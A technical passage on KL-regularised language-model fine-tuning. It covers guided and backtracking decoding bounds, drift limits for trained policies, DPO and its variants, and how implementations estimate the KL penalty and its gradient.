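No one can check that ẑ is accurate at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove another theorem under a weaker assumption. At each position, the averages of ẑ/z and z/ẑ over prefixes written by π* must both be at most 1 + ε. The theorem also drops the requirement of a known reward for complete responses. The number of steps rises to order T⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, and the conclusion is weaker. Except for a fraction δ of what π* writes, no response is less likely under the sampler than under π* by a factor of more than

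48T(1 + ε)²/δ

For T = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, this factor is about 580,000. That is far better than the worst case for ordinary guided decoding, where the factor can grow exponentially with T. A developer could draw many responses and keep the best. But the theorem gives no bound on drift, because it only ensures that good responses do not become too rare and does not limit how likely bad ones become.

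Even the weaker assumption is stronger than what regression normally guarantees, because the training data come from the reference rather than π*. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with binary tokens in which only responses that begin with T/2 zeros receive any reward, and π* gives one secret ending at least half of its probability. The function ẑ is exact for the first half of the response but contains no information about the secret ending. With 40 tokens, its average relative error under the reference is below one in a million, because the reference almost never begins a response with 20 zeros. Yet for some secret endings, a method that relies on ẑ alone has less than a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of writing the response that π* favours.

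They also show that neither a small absolute error in ẑ nor a small mean squared error in β ln ẑ is enough. If the absolute error never exceeds εZ, where Z is the desirability of the empty response, then adding εZ to every estimate satisfies the weaker assumption with 2ε in place of ε. This partial remedy requires knowing Z at least approximately.

### Experiments and later work

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete response to save time, which they acknowledge can bias the output. They trained ẑ by regression on the three-letter task with responses of 5 to 10 letters. The backtracking sampler came closer to π* than ordinary guided decoding, and its advantage grew with response length.

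Another task tested delayed information, using responses of 32 to 50 binary digits in blocks of four or five. Success depended on the parity of the digits in each block. Parity is hard for networks to learn, but the last digit of each block revealed it. Once ẑ had learned to use these last digits, backtracking found correct responses faster than ordinary guided decoding, even in wall-clock time.

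They also trained a small transformer to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones, and then had it continue a string of round brackets. With a similar number of queries to the model, no setting of two block-by-block methods matched backtracking's combination of accuracy and diversity. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote Python tests, backtracking brought the distribution of test lengths closer to the correct one, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but the types of objects in the tests and the number of distinct tests were about the same.

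In the last experiment, the same model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Here ẑ was a simple rule instead of a trained network. It gave zero to any text with an "e" and otherwise depended only on the number of tokens left. GPT-4o mini judged the sentences from backtracking to be more coherent than those from ordinary guided decoding. All these responses were short, so the experiments don't show whether backtracking is computationally practical for responses of thousands of tokens.

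Several papers extended VGB in 2026. VGB can delete only the latest token, so correcting an early mistake means deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) adapts the walk to models that fill in the tokens of a text in any order, so the walk can erase any position. Jeon, Vuong and Tao prove that the number of steps still grows only with the square of the length if the weights correct for the number of filled positions. Without that correction, convergence can take exponentially long. In their experiments, the sampler repaired faulty bracket strings with near-perfect accuracy and far fewer moves than VGB, and it outperformed best-of-n with equal computation on Sudoku and on designing small molecules.

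*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a more general random process that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outputs. In its tests, larger errors in the guide slowed the sampler but left its final accuracy about the same, consistent with the theory for text.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that misleading scores for partial solutions can also make guided sampling worse than sampling from the unguided model. In one mathematics problem, a search that scored each step only for correctness kept adding correct steps that did not lead to a solution. A score for correctness alone does not estimate z, which depends on how likely the text is to end well.

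### Distance from π* and drift from the reference

The errors discussed so far concern KL(π̂‖π*), the distance from the optimum, which can be very different from the drift, KL(π̂‖π_ref). The decoder with the delayed value function is 120 nats from π* but has zero drift. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.5 and T = 1,000, the decoder drifts by 426 nats, but π* itself drifts by 405, so the errors in ẑ account for only about 20.

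If ẑ is accurate everywhere to within a factor of 1 + ε, the drift cannot be much larger than that of an exact optimum. The optimality-gap identity gives

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ R/β + KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ R/β + T ln²(1 + ε)/2

With R/β = 10 and T = 1,000, the limit is 14.5 nats for ε = 0.1 and 92 nats for ε = 0.5. The reward-gain bound therefore still holds, with an extra term that grows with response length. The ratio bound weakens more, since the extra factor can be as large as (1 + ε)^{2T}.

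A developer can limit drift regardless of the accuracy of ẑ by clipping the bonus that guidance adds to each logit, ln ẑ(prefix + token), to between −c and c. No token's log-ratio can then exceed 2c, so the drift of a response of T tokens is at most 2cT. Applying the variance bound to each token gives a limit of c²T/2, which is tighter when c is less than 4.

Wang, Bi and Song (2026), in *Q-Steer*, use this kind of clipping in a system that generates molecules as strings of symbols. Their guide estimates the average reward after each token rather than the average of exp(r/β), and they note that it is not an exact transformation of the kind that produces π*. The guide raised the average score of the distinct valid molecules for all eight combinations of model and training method, but also produced more duplicates.

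They set c to 5, which prevents a few extreme estimates from dominating but hardly limits drift. Bonuses that span 10 nats can cause up to 6.7 nats of drift per token, or 335 nats over 50 tokens. Actual drift should be much smaller, because they scale the bonuses so that most are well below 1. To guarantee at most 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, c would have to be about 0.14. Guidance could then change the relative odds of two tokens by at most a third at any step, even where one of them would ruin the response. Small changes could still accumulate in a single response, so the probability ratio could in principle reach e²⁸³.

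A developer can also measure the drift directly. Ordinary guided decoding calculates both the original and the adjusted probability of every token, so the log-ratio of a response's adjusted to original probability, averaged over sampled responses, gives an unbiased estimate. Backtracking makes this harder because the walk can reach the same response by many routes, and the decoder does not calculate their total probability.

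## What a trained policy inherits from the theory

Most developers update the model's own weights by gradient steps on J instead of steering a frozen model while it writes. This produces a policy π at an unknown distance from π*. One bound on drift still holds for π, because its proof only requires that the policy score at least as well as the reference on J.

### A limit that survives approximation

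The reward-gain bound carries over unchanged. If J(π) ≥ J(π_ref), then

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ) / β ≤ R/β

A second limit uses the earlier result, based on Pinsker's inequality, that the average reward can rise by at most R√(KL/2). Substituting this for the reward gain and solving for the KL gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(2β²)

This limit is the smaller of the two when β is above R/2. It is four times the variance bound for π*, because a policy can drift further than the optimum and still have a higher J than the reference. With a strong penalty, the exact optimum for β/2 drifts about four times as far as the one for β, and its J, computed with β, is almost as low as the reference's.

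Neither proof depends on the network's architecture or the training algorithm. Training normally starts from the reference's weights, so the network can represent the reference. The best policy it can represent must therefore satisfy both limits. A small network trained to replace a larger reference may be unable to represent it, so its best policy may not satisfy them. If J(π) is below J(π_ref) by δ, the first limit becomes (E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + δ)/β.

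In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) state the R/β limit for policies trained on a learned reward. Their rewards lie between −R′ and R′, so the limit is 2R′/β. They consider bounded rewards realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise the reward model's output. The limit holds however inaccurate the reward model is, because it depends on the range of the reward used in training.

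To check the condition, a developer samples responses from both policies and measures their average rewards and the average log-ratio. The log-ratio also measures the drift directly, provided the KL estimate is sound, so after training the theorem is mainly useful as a warning. If the drift exceeds R/β, the policy is worse than the untrained reference on its own objective, and the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint.

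The other guarantees for π* weaken or disappear:

| Quantity limited | Exact optimum | Any policy with J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, any β | R/β | R/β |
| Drift, useful when β is large | R²/(8β²) | R²/(2β²) |
| Drift, if the reference gives the best responses probability p | ln(1/p) | no limit from p alone |
| Probability ratio of any response | exp(R/β) | no limit |

A limited network can drift further than π* even when training finds the best policy the network can represent. Take the two-letter tree in which only "ab" earns a reward and β = 0.5, and suppose that the network can't condition its second letter on its first. Its best policy writes "a" first and "b" second, each with probability 0.84. This policy drifts by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.47 for π*, because it makes "b" more likely even after a wrong first letter, when the reward can no longer be earned. Its drift therefore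 exceeds the variance bound for π*, which is 0.5 nats.

The best-response bound fails when a policy settles on one of several correct answers. In the earlier example with five responses, a policy that always writes the first correct one has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference, which exceeds ln(1/p) = 0.69. At β = 0.1, this policy has a J of 0.77, above the reference's 0.5.

### Rare outcomes

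The ratio bound is the guarantee that keeps rare harmful behaviour rare under π*, and a tiny optimality gap is enough to break it. Let β = 0.1 and R = 1, and take an outcome to which π* gives probability 10⁻⁹. Raise its probability to 0.01 and scale everything else down in proportion. The KL divergence from π* is

0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.151 nats

so J falls by only 0.015. If the reference also gives this outcome a probability of about 10⁻⁹, the ratio is ten million, whereas no response under π* can exceed 22,026.

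A loss of 0.015 is easy to miss. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.016. A developer who read those responses would see the outcome about ten times, but would probably miss it if it were much rarer. Raising the outcome's probability to one in 100,000 lowers J by less than 0.00001 and still makes the outcome 10,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

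The condition J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) permits much more. Suppose π* improves on the reference's J by 0.5. A policy could then produce the same outcome 27% of the time, follow π* otherwise, and still match the reference's J. Nothing in particular would lead gradient descent to such a policy, but a network's weights affect many behaviours, so training on some responses can change the probabilities of others that training never sampled.

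### Prompts

The limit R/β holds for π* on every prompt, but for a trained policy it holds only on average over the training prompts. The same weights are used for all prompts, so gains on some can offset losses on others. If β = 0.1 and training raises J by 0.2 on 99% of prompts, the policy could drift by 198 nats on the remaining 1%, with no gain in reward there, before its average J fell to the reference's.

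Because KL is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how common such prompts are. If the average drift is at most K, at most a fraction 1/c of prompts can drift by more than cK. With an average of 10 nats, at most one prompt in ten drifts by more than 100 nats, and at most one in a hundred by more than 1,000. For a kind of prompt that makes up a fraction f of the training distribution, the average drift is at most K/f. With the same 10-nat average and an f of one in 10,000, this bound is 100,000 nats, which is too large to be informative.

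New prompts from the training distribution give a fair estimate of the policy's average drift from the reference. The theorem does not limit drift on prompts that this distribution never produces. A policy could match the reference on every prompt from the distribution and do anything on other prompts without changing J. Low drift on ordinary questions is therefore no evidence of low drift on prompts that attackers write, which the developer would have to include in the measurement.

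### Distance from the optimum

If the optimality gap, β ln Z − J(π), is small enough, the trained policy is nearly the same as π*. But the gap can be hard to measure, because estimating Z by sampling can take exponentially many responses.

One can try to avoid Z by checking a property that only π* has. *Advantage Matching* proves that a policy is optimal exactly when the log-ratio of every action equals its advantage divided by β, where the advantage includes future KL penalties and is calculated for the policy itself. For whole responses, this means that

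r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

is the same for every response y. A developer can calculate this quantity for sampled responses and see how much it varies. But the theorem concerns every response, including those the policy no longer writes. For the earlier policy that drops half of π*'s probability, the quantity is constant across all samples, although the gap is 0.69β.

The gap is easier to estimate for right-or-wrong rewards, because Z then depends only on how often the reference is right. If it is right 1% of the time, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate that rate to within about 10% of its value. At β = 0.1, this gives J(π*) to within about 0.01 and the KL from π* to within about 0.1 nats. The developer has to repeat the estimate for every prompt, and the method fails when correct answers are too rare to appear in the sample.

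### How much data the optimum needs

Even a perfect optimiser can only maximise J for what it has learned about the rewards and the environment. Liu calculates how much data the environment requires when the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not. With N state–action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, reaching an optimality gap of ε takes about

N H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

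samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better over most of the range of ε. The number grows as 1/ε² while ε is above β, and only as 1/ε below it. The gap is β times the KL from π*, so the change comes at one nat. Below that, reaching a KL of κ nats takes about NH³/(β²κ) samples, and halving β at the same κ quadruples the data.

The faster rate comes from the exponential form of π*. If the estimated action values have errors f, the resulting policy is π* reweighted by exp(f/β) and normalised. When f is small compared with β, the policy's KL from π* is about Var(f)/(2β²), and the gap is β times that KL, or about Var(f)/(2β). Value errors of order 1/√n therefore produce a gap of order 1/n. When f is large compared with β, the policy puts almost all its probability on the wrong action, and the gap is proportional to the error. In Liu's simulations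 with H = 40, the measured gap followed this pattern to within a factor of 3.6, from 100 samples per pair to 30 million.

Plain text generation breaks Liu's assumptions in two ways. The transitions are deterministic and already known, so they don't have to be learned, and developers don't know the reward. The theorem is more relevant to agents that use unpredictable tools, but it counts every state separately, and an agent's state is its entire history. One factor in the theorem would be smaller for such agents. Liu shows that the factor H³ comes from returning to the same uncertain state many times and becomes H² when that is impossible, and a growing text never returns to an earlier state.

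Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study a problem closer to text. The learner gets n responses written by the reference, each with a noisy score, and must choose a policy without collecting more. Their algorithm averages the scores of each response, subtracts a margin that shrinks as the number of scores grows, and applies the formula for π* to the result. With S prompts, A possible responses and a maximum ratio C between π* and the reference, the gap is about

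SAC/(βn) if β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) otherwise

Proven lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors. Even with 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses to each, C = 10 and β = 0.1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about a billion scored responses. For free-form text, the number of possible responses per prompt, A, is astronomically large. The result is similar when the learner chooses which responses to score. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* finds that the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with time, but in proportion to the number of possible responses.

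These rates treat every response as unrelated to every other, whereas a network learns about one response from similar ones. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, therefore replace the count of responses with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions, ln N_r. Their method first scores responses from the reference, fits a reward, and then scores responses from the resulting policy. It needs about

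max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · ln N_r

scores, where D² measures coverage: how much two candidate rewards can disagree on a single response, relative to their average squared disagreement on the reference's responses. If two candidates differ only on a response that the reference writes once in a million times, D² is at least a million. The other factor is large too. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters gives a value of ln N_r of up to 11 billion, so even with perfect coverage the formula could ask for 10¹³ scores at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

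Developers use far less data than that, so either real problems are much easier than the worst case or trained policies are far from π* for the true reward. The theorem doesn't show which. It also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the learner can compute the exact optimum for any reward, which gradient training only approximates.

### Training on logged preferences

The drift limit requires a policy whose J is at least the reference's, and some popular methods never evaluate J. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimises the average of

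−ln σ( β ln( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − β ln( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u})

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as implicitly including a KL penalty of strength β. This is accurate if the implicit reward is right for every response, because the policy is then π*. But the loss only includes responses from the data. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the reference enters the loss through the difference between the policy's margin and the reference's margin on each logged pair.

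Suppose the reference gives the two responses in a pair probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. If the trained policy divides both by 100, the loss is the same as if it had kept them, and 99.5% of its probability is left for other responses. If all of that goes to text to which the reference gives a probability of one in a billion, the drift is 20.6 nats, and the loss does not penalise it.

Song and colleagues prove that accurate learning on the data does not prevent this. In their example, the reference gives probability to only two of three possible responses, and the implicit reward is slightly too low for both. The missing probability goes to the third response, so the KL is infinite and J is minus infinity. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 on both responses moves 9.5% of the probability to the third. If the reference instead gave the third response probability 10⁻⁹, as a real language model might,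 that response would contribute 1.7 nats to the KL.

A policy trained on J with a bounded reward can't do this, because its own samples would include the third response and incur the penalty. Song and colleagues prove that the gap of such a policy is at most of order C√e, where e is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference's responses and C is the largest probability ratio, relative to the reference, of any policy within 2R′/β nats of it. For DPO, C has to cover every policy the network could represent. The advantage may be small in practice because, as they note, a KL limit still allows ratios as large as exp(KL/π(y)), which is e¹⁰⁰⁰ for a response with probability 0.01 and a KL of 10 nats.

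Their remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own responses, which need no human labels. They compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of at most 53 tokens. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO reduced the drift from 44.9 nats to 27.1 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. With 2.8 billion parameters, it reduced the drift from 69.0 nats to 49.0 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Even with HyPO, the drift is 0.5 nats per token or more, which is large for such short texts.

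A KL penalty on the policy's own samples doesn't solve the problem of untested responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference model produces a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), and all other responses are worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in n logged pairs. In that case the data don't show which of the two is better, and the fitted reward may be higher for the wrong one.

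For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the exact KL-regularised optimum for the wrong reward produces the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.02, against 0.25 for the reference. It drifts 7.1 nats from the reference, well within the limit of R/β = 20, and it passes the check on J, which uses the learned reward.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. The optimal ratio is then at most of order 1 + R/β instead of exp(R/β). In the same example, the optimal χPO policy produces the safe response 99.5% of the time and the worthless one 0.5% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.497.

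χPO protects against the worst case. If the fitted reward were equally likely to favour either rare response, both methods would average about 0.5 here, because χPO also ignores the better response when the reward is right. But when many responses are untested, the highest estimate is more likely to be an error, so caution should help on average too. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO competes with any policy whose responses the reference covers well, provided the network can represent the χPO optimum. The amount of data DPO needs depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent.

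They tested both methods on summarisation with a model of one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the win rates against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally at the usual setting in the first row, so the experiment shows that χPO degrades less at bad settings, but not that its best result is better. χPO also drifted less at the same β, as expected from a stronger penalty.

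DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses during training. In the example with rare responses, this is a symptom of failure, because the probability moves to an untested response. Song and colleagues describe a case where the drop is necessary, because the data contain only mediocre responses and the network correctly infers that an unseen one is better. Responses sampled from the policy can be used to distinguish the two cases, which the training data alone can't do.

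*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward implied by a single reasoning step includes a term that depends on the text so far. This term cancels in a comparison of two complete responses to the same prompt, but generally not in a comparison of separate steps. DPO applied to steps therefore fits something other than the reward unless it corrects for this term.

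### Overconfident references

A limit on drift is only as useful as the reference. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a network fitted to a few expert demonstrations. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions in each state. Its variance collapsed towards zero in states unlike the demonstrations, where the network should have been least certain.

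If the policy and the reference are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the KL is Δ²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.1 gives a KL of 0.5 nats when σ = 0.1, but 5,000 nats when σ = 0.001. In a state where σ = 0.001, a policy limited to R/β = 10 nats can move its mean by only 0.0045. The limit on drift still holds there, but it keeps the policy close to a reference mean that is only a guess.

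Rudner and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the penalty grows as 1/σ², where σ² is the reference's variance, which makes training unstable when the variance is small. To test this, they fixed the reference's mean actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance. Smaller variances led to larger penalties, larger gradients and worse policies.

Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the penalty still pulled the policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. Using a Gaussian process as the reference worked. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a test where a robotic hand had to open a door, all the references had the same mean actions. Policies trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 20% for those trained with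 variances from neural networks.

Language models choose among tokens, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. But a reference model fine-tuned on a narrow set of answers could be similarly overconfident on unfamiliar prompts. Correcting a confident mistake would then use up much of the permitted drift.

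## The KL penalty as it is implemented

The limits derived so far assume that training penalises the KL divergence over whole responses. No program can sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates the penalty from the tokens the model sampled, then differentiates the estimate to get a gradient. Even an estimate that is right on average can have the wrong gradient, and training then maximises something other than J.

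### Three estimators

Let α be the ratio π/π_ref for one sampled token, given the text before it. John Schulman described three estimators in a 2020 blog post, and programmers call them k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = ln α

k2 = (ln α)²/2

k3 = 1/α − 1 + ln α

If the tokens come from π, k1 averages KL(π‖π_ref) by definition, although single values can be negative. k3 adds the term 1/α − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under π because the reference's probabilities sum to 1, so k3 has the same average as k1, and k3 is never negative. k2 is biased, but close to the KL when α is near 1.

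k3 is unbiased only if the policy can still write everything that the reference writes. The earlier policy that drops half of the reference's responses has α = 2 for all the rest, so k3 is always 0.19 although the drift is 0.69 nats. A real network gives no token a probability of exactly zero, but responses too rare to appear in the sample have much the same effect.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared estimators on a small model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The k1 estimate of the drift was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the k3 estimate was 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's bias to numerical instability and its large spread to negative reviews that the fine-tuned model rarely writes. The test used probability ratios for whole reviews, which are more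 extreme than the single-token ratios that training code normally uses.

### From estimates to gradients

The policy affects the average penalty in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and by changing which tokens appear. For any estimator k, the product rule gives

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇ln π]

If a programmer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and computes only E_π[∇k]. If they instead subtract k from the reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm computes only E_π[k ∇ln π].

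The derivatives needed for the loss are

∇k1 = ∇ln π, ∇k2 = ln α · ∇ln π, ∇k3 = (1 − 1/α) ∇ln π

The average of ∇ln π under π is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so using k1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. The average of ln α · ∇ln π is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so k2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. The average gradient of k3 is −Σ π_ref ∇ln π, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

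The table applies this to the earlier two-response example, where the reference gives A probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.5. The true KL is 0.511 nats, and its derivative with respect to the logit of A is 0.549.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 | 0.549 | 0.281 |
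| k3 | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 | 0.400 | 0.149 |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the same three loss gradients, although they call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL. They describe the effect of k3 in the loss as accidental. Multiplying the added term 1/α − 1 by any constant c would leave the estimator unbiased but make the penalty's gradient c times as large, so the gradient would vanish at c = 0.

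k3 in the reward is worse than a weak penalty. Its gradient is that of KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π), which falls without limit as the policy abandons something the reference writes. If the reference gives a token probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, then k3 is 94 whenever the token appears. The reward falls by 94β, and the token becomes rarer still. With k1 the same token would earn a bonus of 4.6β, which pulls its probability back up.

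Experimental results match these calculations. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at several settings, and at the stable settings the results resembled those of training without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

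### The optimum under the forward KL

k3 in the loss is therefore a working penalty, but for a different objective, E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a constant λ gives r + βπ_ref/π = λ, and so

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tang and Munos state this formula too. In a simulated problem with 100 actions, they found that training with k3 in the loss converged to this policy and not to π*.

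In the right-or-wrong example with R = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference that succeeds 1% of the time, λ = 1.0011 and the optimum succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 99.6% under the reverse KL. The forward KL looks like the stricter penalty in the first row of the table, but not in the other rows, where success is rarer under the reference.

| Reference success rate | Success under π* | Drift of π*, nats | Success under the forward-KL optimum | Its drift, nats |
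|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 0.901 | 3.83 |
| One in a million | 0.022 | 0.19 | 0.900 | 12.1 |
| One in a trillion | 0.00000002 | 0.00 | 0.900 | 24.5 |

In the last two rows the drift exceeds R/β, which is 10 nats. The forward-KL optimum gives the rewarded response a probability of about 1 − β, however rare that response is under the reference. This is because moving a total probability m to responses that the reference almost never produces adds only about −ln(1 − m) nats of forward KL. Moving 0.9 adds 2.3 nats, a penalty of 0.23 in units of reward. Neither the drift limit nor the ratio bound holds for this optimum.

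The argument behind the drift limit still applies to the forward KL, so a policy that does at least as well as the reference on the forward-KL objective has KL(π_ref‖π) ≤ R/β. This bound limits how rare the reference's existing behaviour can become, which protects against forgetting, but it does little to prevent new behaviour that the reward overrates. The last row is an extreme case because a trained model will seldom find a one-in-a-trillion response by sampling, but one-in-a-million responses do turn up in long training runs.

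When drift is small, the two KLs are nearly equal and the choice matters less. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and drift as the correct gradient. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. In that experiment, the correct per-token gradient steadily reduced KL(π‖π_ref), while k3 in the loss made little progress.

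### Costs that later tokens incur

Even the right gradient for each token does not add up to the right gradient for a response. A token determines which texts can follow, and the policy may be close to the reference after some of them and far from it after others. The gradient of the whole response's KL is

E_π[ Σ_t ( Σ_{s≥t} ln α_s ) ∇ln π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ]

so each token carries the log-ratios of all later tokens as well as its own. k2 in the loss keeps only the term with s = t. k1 in the reward includes the later terms automatically, because reinforcement learning credits each token with everything that follows.

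The omission can be large. Suppose a response has 20 letters, each "a" or "b" with probability 0.5 under the reference, and the reward is 1 for twenty a's and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.1. Writing twenty a's every time would mean a drift of 13.9 nats and a penalty of 1.39, which exceeds the reward, so π* writes them only 2.1% of the time and drifts by 0.18 nats. Suppose training instead penalizes each letter only for its own KL. After nineteen a's, one more "a" raises the reward from 0 to 1 and adds at most 0.69 nats, a penalty of 0.069, so the policy writes it with probability 0.99995. The same calculation then applies to the nineteenth letter, and so on back to the first. If training converges, the policy will write twenty a's 99.9% of the time and drift by 13.8 nats.

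This exceeds R/β, and J is −0.39, whereas the reference's J is almost zero. With a per-token penalty in the loss, the limit of R/β applies to each token separately, so the limit for a response of T tokens is TR/β, or 10,000 nats for 1,000 tokens at R/β = 10.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the missing term for GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Moving the penalty into the reward before this division causes another problem when every response in a group is correct. The rewards then differ only through the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so a tiny difference in log-ratio has as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, training with the penalty in the reward collapsed at all three model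 sizes.

The proposed method, FRPO, normalises the rewards first and subtracts the penalty afterwards:

A_t = (r − group average)/(group standard deviation) − β Σ_{s≥t} ln α_s

This takes about ten more lines of code and no extra passes through the model. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it had the best success rate within 16 attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the rate was 45.2%, compared with 22.0% for k3 in the loss and 27.5% without a penalty. Results were mixed on a 4-billion-parameter model, where k3 in the loss did better on the same AIME problems, at 50.9% against 42.2%. The error estimates come from resampling answers, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

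FRPO does not restore π* either, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the reward. For right-or-wrong scores and large groups, the paper shows that GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the success rate. Near p = 1, this function rises more steeply than the KL penalty, so in the example with a 1% success rate and β = 0.1, the optimum never gives a wrong answer, whereas π* is wrong 0.4% of the time.

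Shah and colleagues did not see a collapse with k1 in the reward, but their algorithms do not divide by the standard deviation. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison used the same β for both methods but did not match their drift. Lower values of β improved both methods, so part of the advantage may come from a penalty that is effectively weaker. Consistent with the derivation, the forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss.

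The imitation experiment by Tang and Munos is a cleaner test because its only objective was to reduce KL(π‖π_ref). Including the later log-ratios lowered the divergence faster than the best per-token method did.

### Exact KL at each position

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so code can calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and sum these values along the sampled text. This is called Rao–Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known. Only the prefixes remain random. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, never negative, and at least as precise as k1. In their test with film reviews, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

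Better precision also helped in training. Across five runs with each method, reward and drift varied widely under k1's gradient but were consistent under the exact per-token version. Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models with each method, at β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and drift, 76% were trained with the exact version.

Their gradient is the local gradient plus a second term, the KL at each position multiplied by the gradient of the prefix's log-probability. The second term accounts for the effect of earlier tokens on the KL at later positions. Adding the exact KLs to the loss and differentiating omits this term, so the example with twenty a's comes out the same even though the KL values are exact.

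### Samples from a different policy

All these results assume that the tokens come from the policy being trained. In practice, developers generate responses in large batches and update the model several times per batch, so many samples come from an older version of the model. Sampling and training also often run on different software, which can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

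Call the distribution that produced the samples μ. The average of k1 is then

E_μ[ln α] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

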